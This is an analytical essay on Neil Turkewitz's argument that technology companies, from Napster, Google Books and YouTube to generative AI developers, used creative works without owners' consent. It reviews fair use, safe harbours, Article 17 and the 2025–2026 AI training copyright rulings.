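# Neil Turkewitz on permissionless innovation, from Napster to generative AI

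## Neil Turkewitz's objection to permissionless innovation

Neil Turkewitz is a copyright advocate who spent about three decades in the recording industry and now writes about technology and the arts. His main complaint is that technology companies built large businesses on creative work without first asking the people who made it, and that governments allowed this in the name of innovation. Defenders of the practice often appeal to permissionless innovation, the principle that people may, by default, try new technologies and business models without approval. Turkewitz has since made the same complaint about the companies that train generative AI on existing works.

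Turkewitz spent most of that career at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the US record labels, and left in May 2016 as Executive Vice President, International. In *A Tribute To RIAA's Neil Turkewitz And An Extraordinary Career*, the RIAA's chairman, Sherman (2016), counted 29 years of service, which puts the start at about 1987. Manne (2016) rounded the figure to 30 in *Truth on the Market welcomes our newest blogger, Neil Turkewitz*. The work was largely diplomatic and included negotiations over TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the WIPO Internet Treaties, which adapted copyright to digital networks. Turkewitz was then senior policy counsel at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank. ICLE's *Neil Turkewitz* page now lists Turkewitz as president of Turkewitz Consulting Group, a member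 of the Artist Rights Alliance and an ICLE policy adviser.

### The copyright rules in dispute

In the United States, a copyright owner has the exclusive rights to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. Anyone else normally needs the owner's consent to do these things. The Illusion of More's *Sedlik v. Kat von D After Warhol*, a commentary on a photographer's suit against a tattoo artist, states the rule in its strongest form: an owner may permit or deny a use "for any reason, at any price". But the owner is often not the creator. Musicians commonly sign their rights over to labels and publishers, and the company's consent is then the one that counts in law.

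Fair use is the main defence for someone who copied without asking. Judges weigh four factors case by case: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was used, and the effect on its market. A transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose or character, does better on the first factor. The Supreme Court limited that advantage in 2023, when it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation for licensing Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph, and the Court held that a new style did not excuse a commercial use with much the same purpose as the photograph's.

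Copyright owners also sue companies over what their customers do, using two forms of secondary liability. Contributory infringement covers those who intentionally encourage or help an infringer. Vicarious infringement covers those who could have supervised the infringer and who profit directly from the infringement. The R Street Institute, another think tank, recounts that in 2024 Universal Music Group and other labels sued the internet provider Verizon on both grounds, accusing it of keeping illegal file-sharers as customers.

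Congress had limited this exposure in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Its safe harbours shield an online service from damages for its users' infringements if the service meets certain conditions. To qualify, a site that hosts uploads must take a work down when the owner sends notice. It must also have neither actual knowledge of the infringement nor "red-flag" knowledge, meaning awareness of facts that make the infringement obvious. Sag (2017) argues in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* that this system changed everyone's incentives so much that copyright online now works very differently from copyright in older media. Turkewitz objects that the service need not ask before the upload, which leaves the owner to find the copy and complain afterwards.

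### A regulator's approval and an owner's consent

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, did most to turn permissionless innovation into a policy doctrine, chiefly in a 2014 book of that name. Thierer asks whether inventors must "seek the blessing of public officials" before releasing their inventions, which the book calls the permission question, and answers that they generally should not have to. In Thierer's view, people should be free to experiment, and governments should deal with harms as they appear. Students For Liberty's *Permissionless innovation*, which draws heavily on the book, describes "a strong presumption in favor" of experiment. Evidence of harm can override a presumption, so the doctrine is less absolute than its name suggests.

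Thierer means permission from regulators. The Mercatus Center's *“Permissionless Innovation” & the Grand Tech Policy Clash of Visions to Come* names government rules and processes as the obstacle, and the notes to *On Innovation*, a podcast by Duffield, Thierer and Matzko (2019), refer to "regulatory approval". The venture capital firm a16z, introducing a 2015 conversation with Thierer, summarized the idea as innovating first and regulating later, with new rules only where existing laws do not apply. Copyright is an existing law, so on a strict reading Thierer's doctrine leaves open whether a start-up may copy a song.

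Others have used the phrase more broadly, some of them before Thierer. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, used it in 2009 for the freedom to launch a service without negotiating with internet providers, which are private companies. Daigle's (2014) *Permissionless Innovation*, subtitled "Openness, not Anarchy", belongs to the same engineering tradition. The idea extends easily from network owners' permission to copyright owners', as Chet Kanojia showed in 2014. Kanojia's company, Aereo, had streamed broadcast television without licences. After it lost in the Supreme Court, Kanojia asked whether the country was moving towards a "permission-based system" for technology. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, had complained in 2010 of a "permission culture" in copyright. That term comes from the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who used it for a culture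 where people create only with permission from the powerful or from earlier creators.

Critics also used the term in its broad sense. David Lowery, a musician and copyright activist, applies it in ArtsJournal's *Silicon Valley’s “Permissionless Innovation” Is Oppressive, Hypocritical, And Ultimately Dangerous* to companies that take songs, lyrics or personal photographs without the owner's permission. Turkewitz's two main essays of 2018 do not contain the phrase, but they criticize the practice Lowery describes, and Turkewitz quotes Lowery among other musicians. Neither essay attacks Thierer's narrower doctrine about regulators.

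### The argument of 2018

The first essay, *On the Internet, Everyone Is A ____(fill in the blank)* (2018), answers a campaign called EveryoneCreates. MPA APAC, the film industry's Asia-Pacific association, reposted it. The campaign's backers, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the internet had made everybody a creator and that stricter copyright would shut most of them out. Turkewitz replied that many people are creative but few make a living from original work. He argued that copyright lets those few "give or deny consent", and that twenty years of internet policy had tolerated ways around that consent for the sake of "so-called innovation".

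Turkewitz published the fuller version that July in Allegro, the magazine of Local 802, the New York musicians' union. *Dissonant Intervals & Bittersweet Symphonies* (Turkewitz, 2018) begins by denying that artists who complain about the internet are against technology, and supports this with artists' testimony. The jazz composer Maria Schneider sold recordings directly to fans online from 2003, covered a $160,000 budget that way and won a Grammy with the result. Lowery recalls musicians running early online discussion groups and building websites before Coca-Cola or Ford had them. The guitarist Marc Ribot has used recording software since the early 1990s and releases music on Spotify. Turkewitz sought out these prominent advocates, and concedes that they may not be representative and that some artists do think digital technology is harmful in itself. Their testimony is enough to answer the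 charge of Luddism, which takes only a few good counterexamples, but it is weaker support for Turkewitz's claim to report the dominant view among artists.

Turkewitz accepts streaming itself but objects that it does not take place on "market conditions rooted in consent". The quoted musicians want not only payment but also a real power to refuse. Miranda Mulholland, a musician and label owner, asks for informed consent, which means permission from someone who knows the consequences. Ribot says a fair market depends on the seller's consent as well as the buyer's willingness. Schneider wants to set a price that reflects the cost of a big-band record, but streaming services offer everyone the same terms.

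Most music on streaming services is licensed, so Turkewitz's position has to be that rights holders agreed under pressure. In an article summarised by Copyhype (2013), a pro-copyright legal blog, the law professor Guy Pessach described how such pressure could work. An upload platform builds its audience with unlicensed works, protected by the safe harbour. Once it dominates, it offers a share of the revenue to creators, who by then must either accept its terms or lose their audience.

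Turkewitz's last premise is that the harm came from law and business practice. He writes that the internet could have widened artists' choices but mostly narrowed them, and that this was "not a natural consequence of the technology itself". He dates the trouble to Napster and blames legislation that failed to deal with piracy and gave certain platforms a competitive advantage because they could rely on infringing copies. A white paper from ICLE explains that a service has little reason to buy a licence if it can earn money from an infringing upload until the owner complains. East Bay Ray, the guitarist of the Dead Kennedys, argues that people made the internet, unlike the weather, and can change it. Turkewitz's remedy is to narrow the safe harbours, with Spotify and similar services as fully licensed partners.

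The argument depends mostly on this premise, which is also the hardest part to establish. Cheap, perfect copies would have hurt record sales under almost any statute, and the essay offers no way to separate that effect from the effect of the safe harbours. Ribot comes closest to offering a test. He says that musicians would have to accept being replaced by a better technology of production, but that people still listen to music that musicians make with much the same tools as twenty years earlier. This is a fair point about file-sharing and streaming, but the concession about better technology becomes awkward once a machine can produce the music.

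Masnick accused Turkewitz of inconsistency. In December 2018 Turkewitz urged Congress not to lock the safe harbours, which he called "the beta version of internet governance", into trade agreements. Techdirt's *Copyright Industry Lobbyists Can't Even Get Their Story Straight On Article 13* replied that Turkewitz had spent years at the RIAA writing other parts of the DMCA into trade agreements, notably its ban on breaking digital locks. This doesn't refute the case against safe harbours, but it weakens the suggestion that the problem with the rules is their age, since the ban dates from the same statute.

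Support for the consent argument also comes from outside the music business. In the essay *Internet of Consent*, the technologist Dash (2025) recounts a similar history and complains that people framed each dispute as innovators against big media, which left out the artists. Copyhype defends consent on philosophical grounds. It argues against Lessig that the opposite of consent is force, so permission is part of freedom, and it cites John Locke's view that a person has no property in a thing that others may take at will.

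### Objections to a consent rule

Some useful things would never have started if their makers had needed everyone's agreement. The standard example is the video recorder. Film studios sued Sony over its Betamax machine, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that taping a programme at home to watch later was fair use and Sony was not liable for selling the recorder. Techdirt's *Copyright Week* (2014) credits that ruling with much of the innovation that followed. The strongest evidence for this objection to requiring consent comes from Turkewitz's own side. Manne (2017) concedes in *Fair use’s fatal conceit*, written in support of a Turkewitz essay, that home taping could not feasibly be licensed or charged for at the time. Copyright owners could only allow all of it or none, and fear of piracy pushed them to refuse, which a strict consent rule would have let them do.

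Manne answers that the problem was temporary. Companies can now license and price recording features, and most viewers who use them already pay, so Manne sees no reason for home taping to remain fair use. On this view, the need for consent grows as the transaction costs of getting it fall. That principle is sensible, but Turkewitz writes of consent as something closer to a right. The principle also gives little help when there are millions of owners. The essayist Gwern raises this problem with the text used to train GPT-3, an early large language model. Gwern argues that US copyright exists to promote progress, so one should ask whether requiring "permission from everyone on the Internet" would speed progress or slow it. Defenders of licensing dispute the implication that it would slow progress. Copyhype argues that licences would attract investment in better collections of data and in tools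 that make clearing rights easier.

The other main objection is that copyright has never required consent for every use. Facts and ideas are free to all, and a reviewer may quote a book even if its author doesn't want it reviewed. Masnick (2017), in *Former RIAA Executive Lets Loose On Fair Use*, accuses Turkewitz of treating support for fair use as a wish for free goods, when its supporters care about free expression and access to knowledge. Congress has also sometimes required payment but not consent, including in the music industry, which Turkewitz defends. Once a songwriter has released a song on record, US law lets anyone else record a cover version for a set fee, even if the songwriter objects.

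Turkewitz does not reject fair use outright. In the 2017 essay that provoked Masnick, he accepts that creators draw on earlier work, but objects that "fair use" often serves as a slogan for companies that want to avoid licences. He goes further in the March 2018 essay, calling the idea of "fair use industries" a contradiction in terms because, he argues, fair use covers only special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal use or unfairly harm its creator. That wording closely follows the test for exceptions in TRIPS, the treaty Turkewitz worked on. The American statute instead uses four factors, and a profitable business can win on them.

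Turkewitz's colleagues at ICLE have defended a position between the two camps. ICLE's *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”* endorses Thierer's doctrine as applied to regulators but denies that it excuses anyone from bargaining with private owners. The post observes that nobody complains about needing a landlord's permission to rent a shop. An update admits that Cerf had private obstacles in mind when he coined the phrase, but holds that the original idea was wrong. It also allows that a true monopolist's refusal might be a problem.

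This is the most workable of the positions, since it lets a company launch a new kind of service without a regulator's approval but still makes it pay for its inputs. The comparison with a landlord is limited, however, because a tenant has no fair use defence, and the post acknowledges that fair use is permissionless by definition. A technology company and a musician could both accept ICLE's rule and still disagree about whether a particular copy needed a contract, and a judge would have to apply the four fair use factors to decide.

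## Napster, Google Books and YouTube, 1999 to 2019

The judges in the Napster and Google Books cases applied the four fair use factors and reached opposite results. YouTube's case depended on the safe harbour instead. None of the three companies had asked copyright owners for permission before it started.

### Napster and the music market of 1999

Shawn Fanning released Napster in 1999, and it became the first widely used service for sharing music files. The company held no recordings. Its software read the names of the MP3s (compressed audio files) on each user's computer and sent them to a central index. A user searched the index for a song, found a computer that had it, and copied the file directly from that computer. Both users then had the whole song, and the copyright owner had not agreed to any of this.

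The record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and in February 2001 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with them on most points. Napster could be secondarily liable only if its users were infringing, so the court first considered their fair use defense, which it rejected on all four factors. A downloaded song served the same purpose as the CD track, songs are creative works, users copied them whole, and the downloads reduced CD sales to students and made it harder for the labels to start selling music online. Napster argued that many users were only sampling music before buying it or downloading songs they already owned on CD. The court answered that the labels already charged for samples, and that a Napster user who copied a CD also offered it to millions of strangers, whereas Betamax owners kept their tapes at home.

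Napster's own liability depended on its central index. The company knew of particular infringing files and could have removed them from the index, which pointed to contributory infringement. It could also bar users, and it gained from a growing audience, which pointed to vicarious infringement. But the judges refused to condemn the technology itself, and they required the labels to tell Napster which files infringed before it had to block them. So even in the record industry's best-known victory, copyright owners had to find the copies and complain, the burden Turkewitz objects to in the safe harbours.

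The Supreme Court has since narrowed the contributory half of this rule. In *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), record labels had sued an internet provider for keeping customers it knew were file-sharers. The Court held that knowledge was not enough and that the provider must have intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it. Napster would probably still lose, because its index served mainly to find infringing copies and *Cox* did not change vicarious liability. A general-purpose service with the same knowledge is now much less likely to be held liable.

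Napster could not filter its index well enough to satisfy the trial judge, and it shut down in July 2001. David, in *Inciting Infringement and Innovation*, connects the closure with the rise of Kazaa and similar networks, which had no central server that a court could shut down. The Nation's *Liberation Musicology*, a comment on the appeal ruling, called the record companies' victory an irreversible calamity for them. The companies lost a large part of their income over the following decade, but subscriptions later brought the industry back to growth. Apple had opened a licensed download store in 2003, and Spotify had launched a licensed streaming service in 2008.

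Turkewitz blames Napster for spreading the idea that people should get music for free, whether or not the artist agrees. He accepts that digital technology greatly increased the time people spend listening, but thinks the growing expectation of free music mattered more. As evidence, he cites the market just before Napster, which he values at $40 billion. He concedes that nobody is entitled to that sum and that the 1999 market had faults, but he thinks the figure shows what the public would pay "when paying isn't purely voluntary".

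The $40 billion is roughly right as a retail figure. IFPI, the record industry's international federation, put worldwide sales in 1999 at about $38.5 billion in shop prices. Labels received much less, because shops and distributors took their share. IFPI's figures for what labels received in 1999, known as trade value, range from about $22 billion to $25 billion, depending on the exchange rates it applies. IFPI now reports trade value, which came to $29.6 billion in 2024. Comparing that with Turkewitz's $40 billion gives a fall of a quarter, but it mixes trade and retail values. Trade value was higher in 2024 than in 1999 in cash terms, but US consumer prices rose by almost 90% over the period, so the real value of the labels' income fell by about a third.

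A real fall of that size after 25 years, with far more people listening, supports Turkewitz's view that the market lost something, but it can't show how much of the loss came from copying without consent. *Inciting Infringement and Innovation* explains that CDs had brought record companies a "perfect storm of profit" because they charged more for a disc that cost less to make, and sold people albums they already owned on vinyl. That was bound to end once listeners had replaced their collections. Licensed download stores also let customers buy one song where they had previously bought an album. Turkewitz says futurists at the time expected a $100 billion market, but that forecast is weaker evidence than the fall itself.

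The lawsuit also did harm. The law professor Michael Carrier interviewed dozens of people from the internet and music businesses about its consequences. Techdirt's *The Aftermath Of Napster* (2013), which draws on his study, describes an "astounding chill" on new digital music services. Founders and investors who failed have a reason to blame the labels, but their complaint is consistent with the slow arrival of licensed services that people wanted to use. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has said that Napster was an example of seeking forgiveness instead of permission, and that this turned out badly for Napster but well for users and eventually for the music industry. The musicians in Turkewitz's essay would not count themselves among those who benefited. Ribot says that their recording budgets collapsed after Napster and that streaming has not repaired the damage.

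### Google Books

Google announced in December 2004 that it would scan the print collections of five major libraries. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), the plan was to digitize and index the books and show "snippets" of them without the copyright owners' permission. A snippet is a few lines around the search term. To produce snippets, Google had to copy entire books, including those still in copyright. Authors and publishers sued in September and October 2005.

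Part of Google's defence was that owners could opt out. A later report by the Congressional Research Service (2010) listed whether that offer could make unauthorized copying lawful as an open legal question. The fantasy writer Hines (2009), in *So Much For “Don’t Be Evil”*, compared the opt-out to taking Google's computers and leaving the company a form to list the ones it wanted to keep. The comparison exaggerates the loss, since an author still has the book after Google scans it, but it correctly shows that the owner has to do the work. Hines would have let Google display some stories if it had "bothered to ask first".

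The parties first proposed a settlement in 2008. Google would have paid $125 million, including at least $60 for each book already scanned, and shared future revenue with rights holders. In return, it could have sold whole out-of-print books unless their rights holders objected. The settlement also covered "orphan" books, whose rights holders cannot be found and so could not have objected. Foreign governments, academics and individual authors opposed the settlement, and the US Department of Justice also raised objections.

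Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. He thought it incongruous with the purpose of copyright to make owners come forward to protect their rights after Google had copied their books without asking, and suggested that an opt-in agreement would remove many of the objections. This ruling came closer to Turkewitz's principle than any other in these three disputes. But the settlement would have let Google sell entire books, which went well beyond the scanning and snippets in the lawsuit. In 2013, Chin ruled that the scanning and snippets were fair use, so Google didn't need the owners' consent for them.

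The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in October 2015. Judge Pierre Leval, who had set out the idea of transformative use in a law review article 25 years earlier, wrote the opinion. By the time of the ruling, the project had made more than 20 million books searchable, according to Techdirt's *Leval On Fair Use And Google Books* (2015). The court held that copying whole books to tell people which ones contain a given word had a highly transformative purpose. The snippets served that purpose by showing readers enough context to judge whether a book interested them.

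The decision also depended on how little Google displayed. It never showed certain parts of each book, so even a determined searcher could assemble only scattered fragments, at most about 16% of the text. It showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, where a few lines may be all a reader wants. The judges accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales, but expected most of these to involve readers looking for a single fact, and copyright does not cover facts. They gave little weight to Google's profit motive and found that the snippets were not a meaningful substitute for the books. Napster had lost on the question of substitution because its users got whole songs.

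The Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to take the case in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), stressing that Google had copied millions of books without consent for a revenue-generating search engine and had given the libraries digital copies in return. The Court declined in April 2016. Techdirt's *Authors Guild Petulantly Whines About How Wrong It Is That The Public Will Benefit From Google Books* quotes Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's director, who responded that according to the ruling Google, "not authors, deserves to profit" from the digitization. Her complaint about fairness has some force, but the fourth fair use factor concerns harm to the market for the work, and an author who earns nothing from a new use has not necessarily lost anything.

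Publishers settled separately with Google in 2012, in a deal that let them withdraw their books. The authors who continued the lawsuit received no payment, and the public got a search tool but not the library of out-of-print books promised in the earlier settlement, which Chin had rejected. Chin was right in principle to object to opt-out, but an opt-in rule would have left the orphan books unread, because nobody could have given consent for them.

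### YouTube and the safe harbour

YouTube, which opened in 2005, stores videos that users upload and streams them to anyone. Many of the early uploads were clips from television, films and records, and the company relied on the 1998 safe harbour to avoid damages for them.

Copyright owners had accepted the safe harbour in exchange for the rest of the DMCA, including its ban on breaking digital locks. Alec French, an advocate for stronger copyright, described the bargain this way at a US Copyright Office discussion in April 2019, according to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's notes, *SESSION 4* (2019). Congress made the bargain when most people used dial-up connections, and record companies later argued that Congress had never had a service like YouTube in mind.

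Google knew that YouTube hosted pirated content when it bought the site in 2006 for $1.65 billion. In *Open Letter to YouTube, “Pushers” of Piracy*, the composer Schneider (2016) quotes remarks that Google employees made before the purchase, which came out in litigation. One called YouTube "a video Grokster", after a file-sharing company that the Supreme Court had ruled against in 2005, and another estimated that 80% of its content was pirated. Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued in 2007 for $1 billion.

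These remarks show that people at Google knew about infringement in general. Menell (2012), a law professor, identified the critical question as whether such general knowledge forfeits the safe harbour. The Second Circuit held that year that it does not. To lose protection because of what it knows, a platform must know of specific infringing items and leave them up, or deliberately avoid finding out about them. It can also lose protection if it profits from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, but the court required more control than the power to delete videos, such as substantial influence over what users do.

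The appeal judges sent the case back with four questions, and in 2013 the trial judge again ruled for YouTube. Viacom could not show which of its clips YouTube had known about. Revision Legal's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Saves YouTube* credits this result with securing the business model of every site that relies on users' uploads. The two companies settled in 2014.

Schneider argues that YouTube's influence over its users has since crossed the legal line. In the letter, Schneider complains that the site lets uploaders earn money from infringing videos, lets them post whole albums without asking any questions, and offers to pay the legal costs of some users who contest a takedown. These practices may well encourage infringement, but they fall short of the Second Circuit's examples, in which a company had dictated what appeared on other people's websites or had openly promoted infringement.

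By then YouTube had gone further than the law required. In 2007 it introduced Content ID, a system that compares each upload with reference files from copyright owners. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, leave it up and collect data on its audience, or take a share of the advertising revenue. According to Tushnet's record of the 2019 discussion, Katherine Oyama of Google said that the vast majority of owners choose a share of the revenue. Oyama also said that claims on users' uploads accounted for more than half of what YouTube paid the music industry.

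Content ID looks like a practical substitute for asking permission first, at least for owners who can use it. YouTube refused Schneider access, so Schneider had to send takedown notices, which is slower. Schneider believes that the company reserves the system for large catalogues whose owners agree to earn money from uploads, and argues that the DMCA entitles any creator to it. The legal argument is doubtful, because the "standard technical measures" that the statute requires platforms to accommodate are tools that copyright owners and platforms have developed together by broad consensus, and Content ID is Google's own. The practical complaint is stronger, since small labels suffer from the same kind of uploads as large ones.

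Even the largest companies found notices inadequate. Universal sent more than 66,000 to protect one Taylor Swift album, *1989*, in addition to nearly 114,000 blocks through Content ID, and still counted at least 1.4 million illegal downloads. MusicRow's *400 Artists, Managers, Industry Organizations Band Together for DMCA Reform* (2016) reports that music trade bodies had notified Google of more than 280 million infringements.

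### The price of a licence and Article 17

The industry complains that the safe harbour lowers the price of a licence. Complete Music Update, a trade newsletter, calls user-upload platforms opt-out streaming services. It explains the labels' reasoning that if a label rejects YouTube's terms, users will upload its music anyway, and the label will have to police the site without being paid. Spotify can't offer the labels' music until they agree, so they can hold out for more money. Turkewitz is referring to this difference when he says that the law gave certain platforms a competitive advantage, and he notes that Spotify and Deezer, another streaming service, joined Europe's creative industries in seeking a change.

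IFPI estimated that Spotify paid record companies about $20 per user in 2015 and YouTube less than $1. The safe harbour cannot explain all of this gap, because many Spotify users pay a subscription and many YouTube users come for something other than music. In *Economic Analysis of Safe Harbour Provisions*, the economist Stan Liebowitz found that the rules cause significant underpayment. CISAC, which represents the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors, commissioned the study. The bargaining argument is convincing without it, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

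Sherman, the RIAA's head, made a different argument, that the safe harbour was meant for passive services. Complete Music Update reports that he cited a statement by YouTube's head of music that most listening on the site came from its recommendations. The argument is persuasive as policy but weaker as a reading of the statute, because the Second Circuit had already held in the Viacom case that YouTube did not lose its protection by automatically listing related videos.

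In response to these complaints, the European Commission proposed in 2016 that upload platforms should have to use content-recognition technology. *Content ID as a Solution to Address the Value Gap* (Darias de las Heras, 2018) tested that idea against YouTube's system. Article 17 of the final 2019 directive (Article 13 in the drafts) went further by treating a platform that organises and promotes large numbers of user uploads for profit as itself communicating those works to the public. *Fixing Copyright Reform* explains that this makes the platform primarily liable for the uploads and removes any hosting safe harbour it may have had before.

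Such a platform can obtain licences. If it fails to get one, it escapes liability by showing that it made its best efforts to get one and to block works that owners had identified, and that it removed infringing copies on notice and tried to keep them from returning. Smaller platforms less than three years old have lighter duties. Users keep the right to quote, review and parody.

Turkewitz welcomed the change. He wrote that Articles 11 and 13 were "designed to create markets where none presently exist", or where unfair competition had spoiled them. (Article 11 gave press publishers rights over online uses of their articles.) Techdirt (2018) quoted the passage to attack it, and pointed out that film and sports companies were meanwhile telling legislators that Article 13 merely codified existing case law. The two accounts conflict, but Turkewitz was more candid, because Article 13 did change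 the law for many platforms.

Copyright owners also disagreed about what they wanted from the directive. At the 2019 discussion, Stan McCoy of the Motion Picture Association complained that it favoured licensing over enforcement. Film companies often sell exclusive rights, so they want uploads removed rather than a licence fee from YouTube. Turkewitz's consent principle covers owners who want to license and those who don't, because consent includes the power to refuse, but Article 17 works better for owners who are willing to license.

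Defenders of the safe harbour reply that open platforms could not have grown without it. Tushnet told a Senate committee that it had helped enable "an explosion of creativity" from traditional and new creators alike. At the Copyright Office, Joshua Lamel of Re:Create, a coalition that favours limits on copyright, said that about 17 million Americans were publishing creative work online without a traditional intermediary. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned about filters, noting that Content ID still mistook birdsong for copyrighted music after a decade of investment. She calculated that with 300,000 uploads a day, an error rate of 0.1 percent would block 300 lawful videos daily. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld Article 17 against a challenge from Poland, but on the understanding that platforms may not use filters that cannot adequately tell lawful uploads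 from unlawful ones.

Sag doubts that anyone can weigh the benefits of safe harbours against their harms, because no common measure exists for the speech they enable, the speech that wrongful takedowns suppress, and the losses to copyright owners. But legislators can narrow the safe harbour instead of keeping or abolishing it entirely. French proposed keeping it for start-ups and requiring licences from companies worth more than $500 million, which would address much of the concern about new platforms. Rachel Wolbers of Engine, a start-up advocacy group, called the EU's version of such an exemption unworkable. A successful start-up soon outgrows it and must then license or filter everything its users have posted.

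## The comparison applied to generative AI, 2022 to 2026

Generative AI revived the dispute over consent in 2022, when ChatGPT and the first widely used image generators were released. Developers train such systems by copying a large collection of works and using it to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Most did not ask the works' owners first. David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, admitted that Midjourney had not, and said there was no real way to "get a hundred million images and know where they're coming from" (Berger, 2024, *Singers and stars try to pump the brakes on AI*).

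Berger's article covers an open letter from the Artist Rights Alliance. More than 200 musicians signed it, complaining that large companies were training models on their work without permission. They said that responsible uses of AI could help music, and did not ask for AI to stop. Turkewitz was cautious about the law at this stage. He told Fortune that anyone who called the legal implications clear, one way or the other, was "making stuff up".

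In October 2025 Turkewitz posted about Meta's wish to remove "frictions" and about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and argued that controls added after training would not hold. OpenAI had just launched the Sora app with an opt-out for copyright owners who did not want their characters in its videos, and within days it promised them something closer to opt-in. Turkewitz's objection resembles his complaint about takedown notices, since both the notices and the controls come after the copying. The objection may be even stronger for generative AI, because YouTube can delete an infringing video, but a trained model has no separate file for each work, and reliably removing a work's influence means retraining the model without it. Developers mostly filter users' requests and the model's outputs instead.

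Filters can still work fairly well against exact copies. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. The figure comes from a defendant and doesn't cover close imitations, but it is evidence against the claim that controls fail to prevent word-for-word copying. Even a perfect filter would not resolve the complaint about consent, because the owner's work would still be in the training data.

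### How the companies obtained the works

Federal judges in California issued the first rulings on training generative models in June 2025, in two lawsuits brought by book authors. Judge William Alsup heard the case against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and held that training on books was fair use. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that this was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy the company owned. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries and kept them as a permanent collection, including books it might never train on. Alsup decided that this collection was not fair use and ordered a trial over it.

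Anthropic settled before the trial for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before legal fees. That is four times the usual minimum of $750 a work for statutory damages in the US, and far below the maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement. The downloads included many duplicates, and the settlement covers only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. The agreement releases the company only from claims over past conduct and gives it no licence for future training. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training.

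*What's Past Is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025), a conference discussion, considers a remark in the New York Times that the settlement was "generative AI's Napster moment". Annemarie Bridy, senior copyright counsel at Google, objected that some reporting had misread the case, since Alsup had ruled for Anthropic on training. She is right, and this limits how far the settlement supports Turkewitz's argument. Anthropic paid for taking pirated copies of books. Under Alsup's ruling, it could have bought one copy of each book, scanned them and trained on them all for the purchase price. Training did not require the authors' consent in either case.

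Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, treated the source of the books differently. Meta had also downloaded them from pirate libraries, but Chhabria judged the downloads together with their purpose of training AI. He left open a claim that Meta had distributed books to strangers while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users normally send pieces of a file to others as they receive it. Of the claims in the two cases, this one most closely resembles Napster, because it concerns whole works passing between people who had not paid for them.

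The disagreement between the two judges has carried over into later cases. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Sag (2026) argues that taking material from unsavoury sources is not a separate use and belongs under the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market. A court taking that approach might count little more than the lost sale of one copy. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in its own brief that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. Alsup's approach of treating the download separately is easier to defend when a company builds a permanent library, which has uses besides training, than when it downloads a book, trains on it and deletes it. But Alsup doubted that even the latter would be lawful if the company could have bought the book.

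### What training does with the works

If a developer obtains its copies lawfully, the dispute is about the training itself. In a keynote published in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), the law professor Pamela Samuelson argued that earlier disruptive technologies mostly let people make whole copies to read, watch or hear. Training instead analyses the relationships among words or parts of images, which in Samuelson's view makes it more like Google Books. Plaintiffs answer that developers copy entire works, often several times, and that the outputs compete with those works.

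Alsup accepted the first account and called the training "spectacularly" transformative. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. They feared a flood of competing works, but Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing works. He did not decide how the law would apply if a model's outputs infringed.

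Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because a person who learns to write cannot produce competing books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He called this harm market dilution and thought it would often defeat a fair use defence. The US Copyright Office had also accepted, in a report the month before, that dilution could count against fair use. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had barely argued the point and offered no useful evidence, so Meta won. Chhabria stressed that his ruling covered only those authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. He expected developers to need permission in many circumstances, and dismissed the idea that this would stop the technology, because companies that badly needed the works would find a way to pay for them.

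Turkewitz's comparison therefore gets more support from a case that Meta won than from Anthropic's large settlement. But the case supports an argument about harm, and a plaintiff would have to prove that harm. An author who had refused permission could still lose under Chhabria's test if their sales had not suffered.

The ruling against ROSS Intelligence is the clearest defeat for an AI developer. ROSS wanted to build a legal search tool to rival Westlaw. It trained its system on about 25,000 of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law), which it obtained through another company. As Samuelson explained, the tool never showed users a headnote, only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. The trial judge first sent the fair use question to a jury, then changed his mind and rejected the defence. In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed that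 the use was not fair.

Under the ROSS decision, an AI company can infringe through training even if its outputs contain nothing that belongs to the copyright owner. But the facts were unusually bad for ROSS because it had used Westlaw's material to build a substitute for Westlaw. The court distinguished generative AI from ROSS's search tool, so it did not decide whether a company may train a chatbot on novels or newspapers. The decision binds federal trial judges in only three states and the US Virgin Islands.

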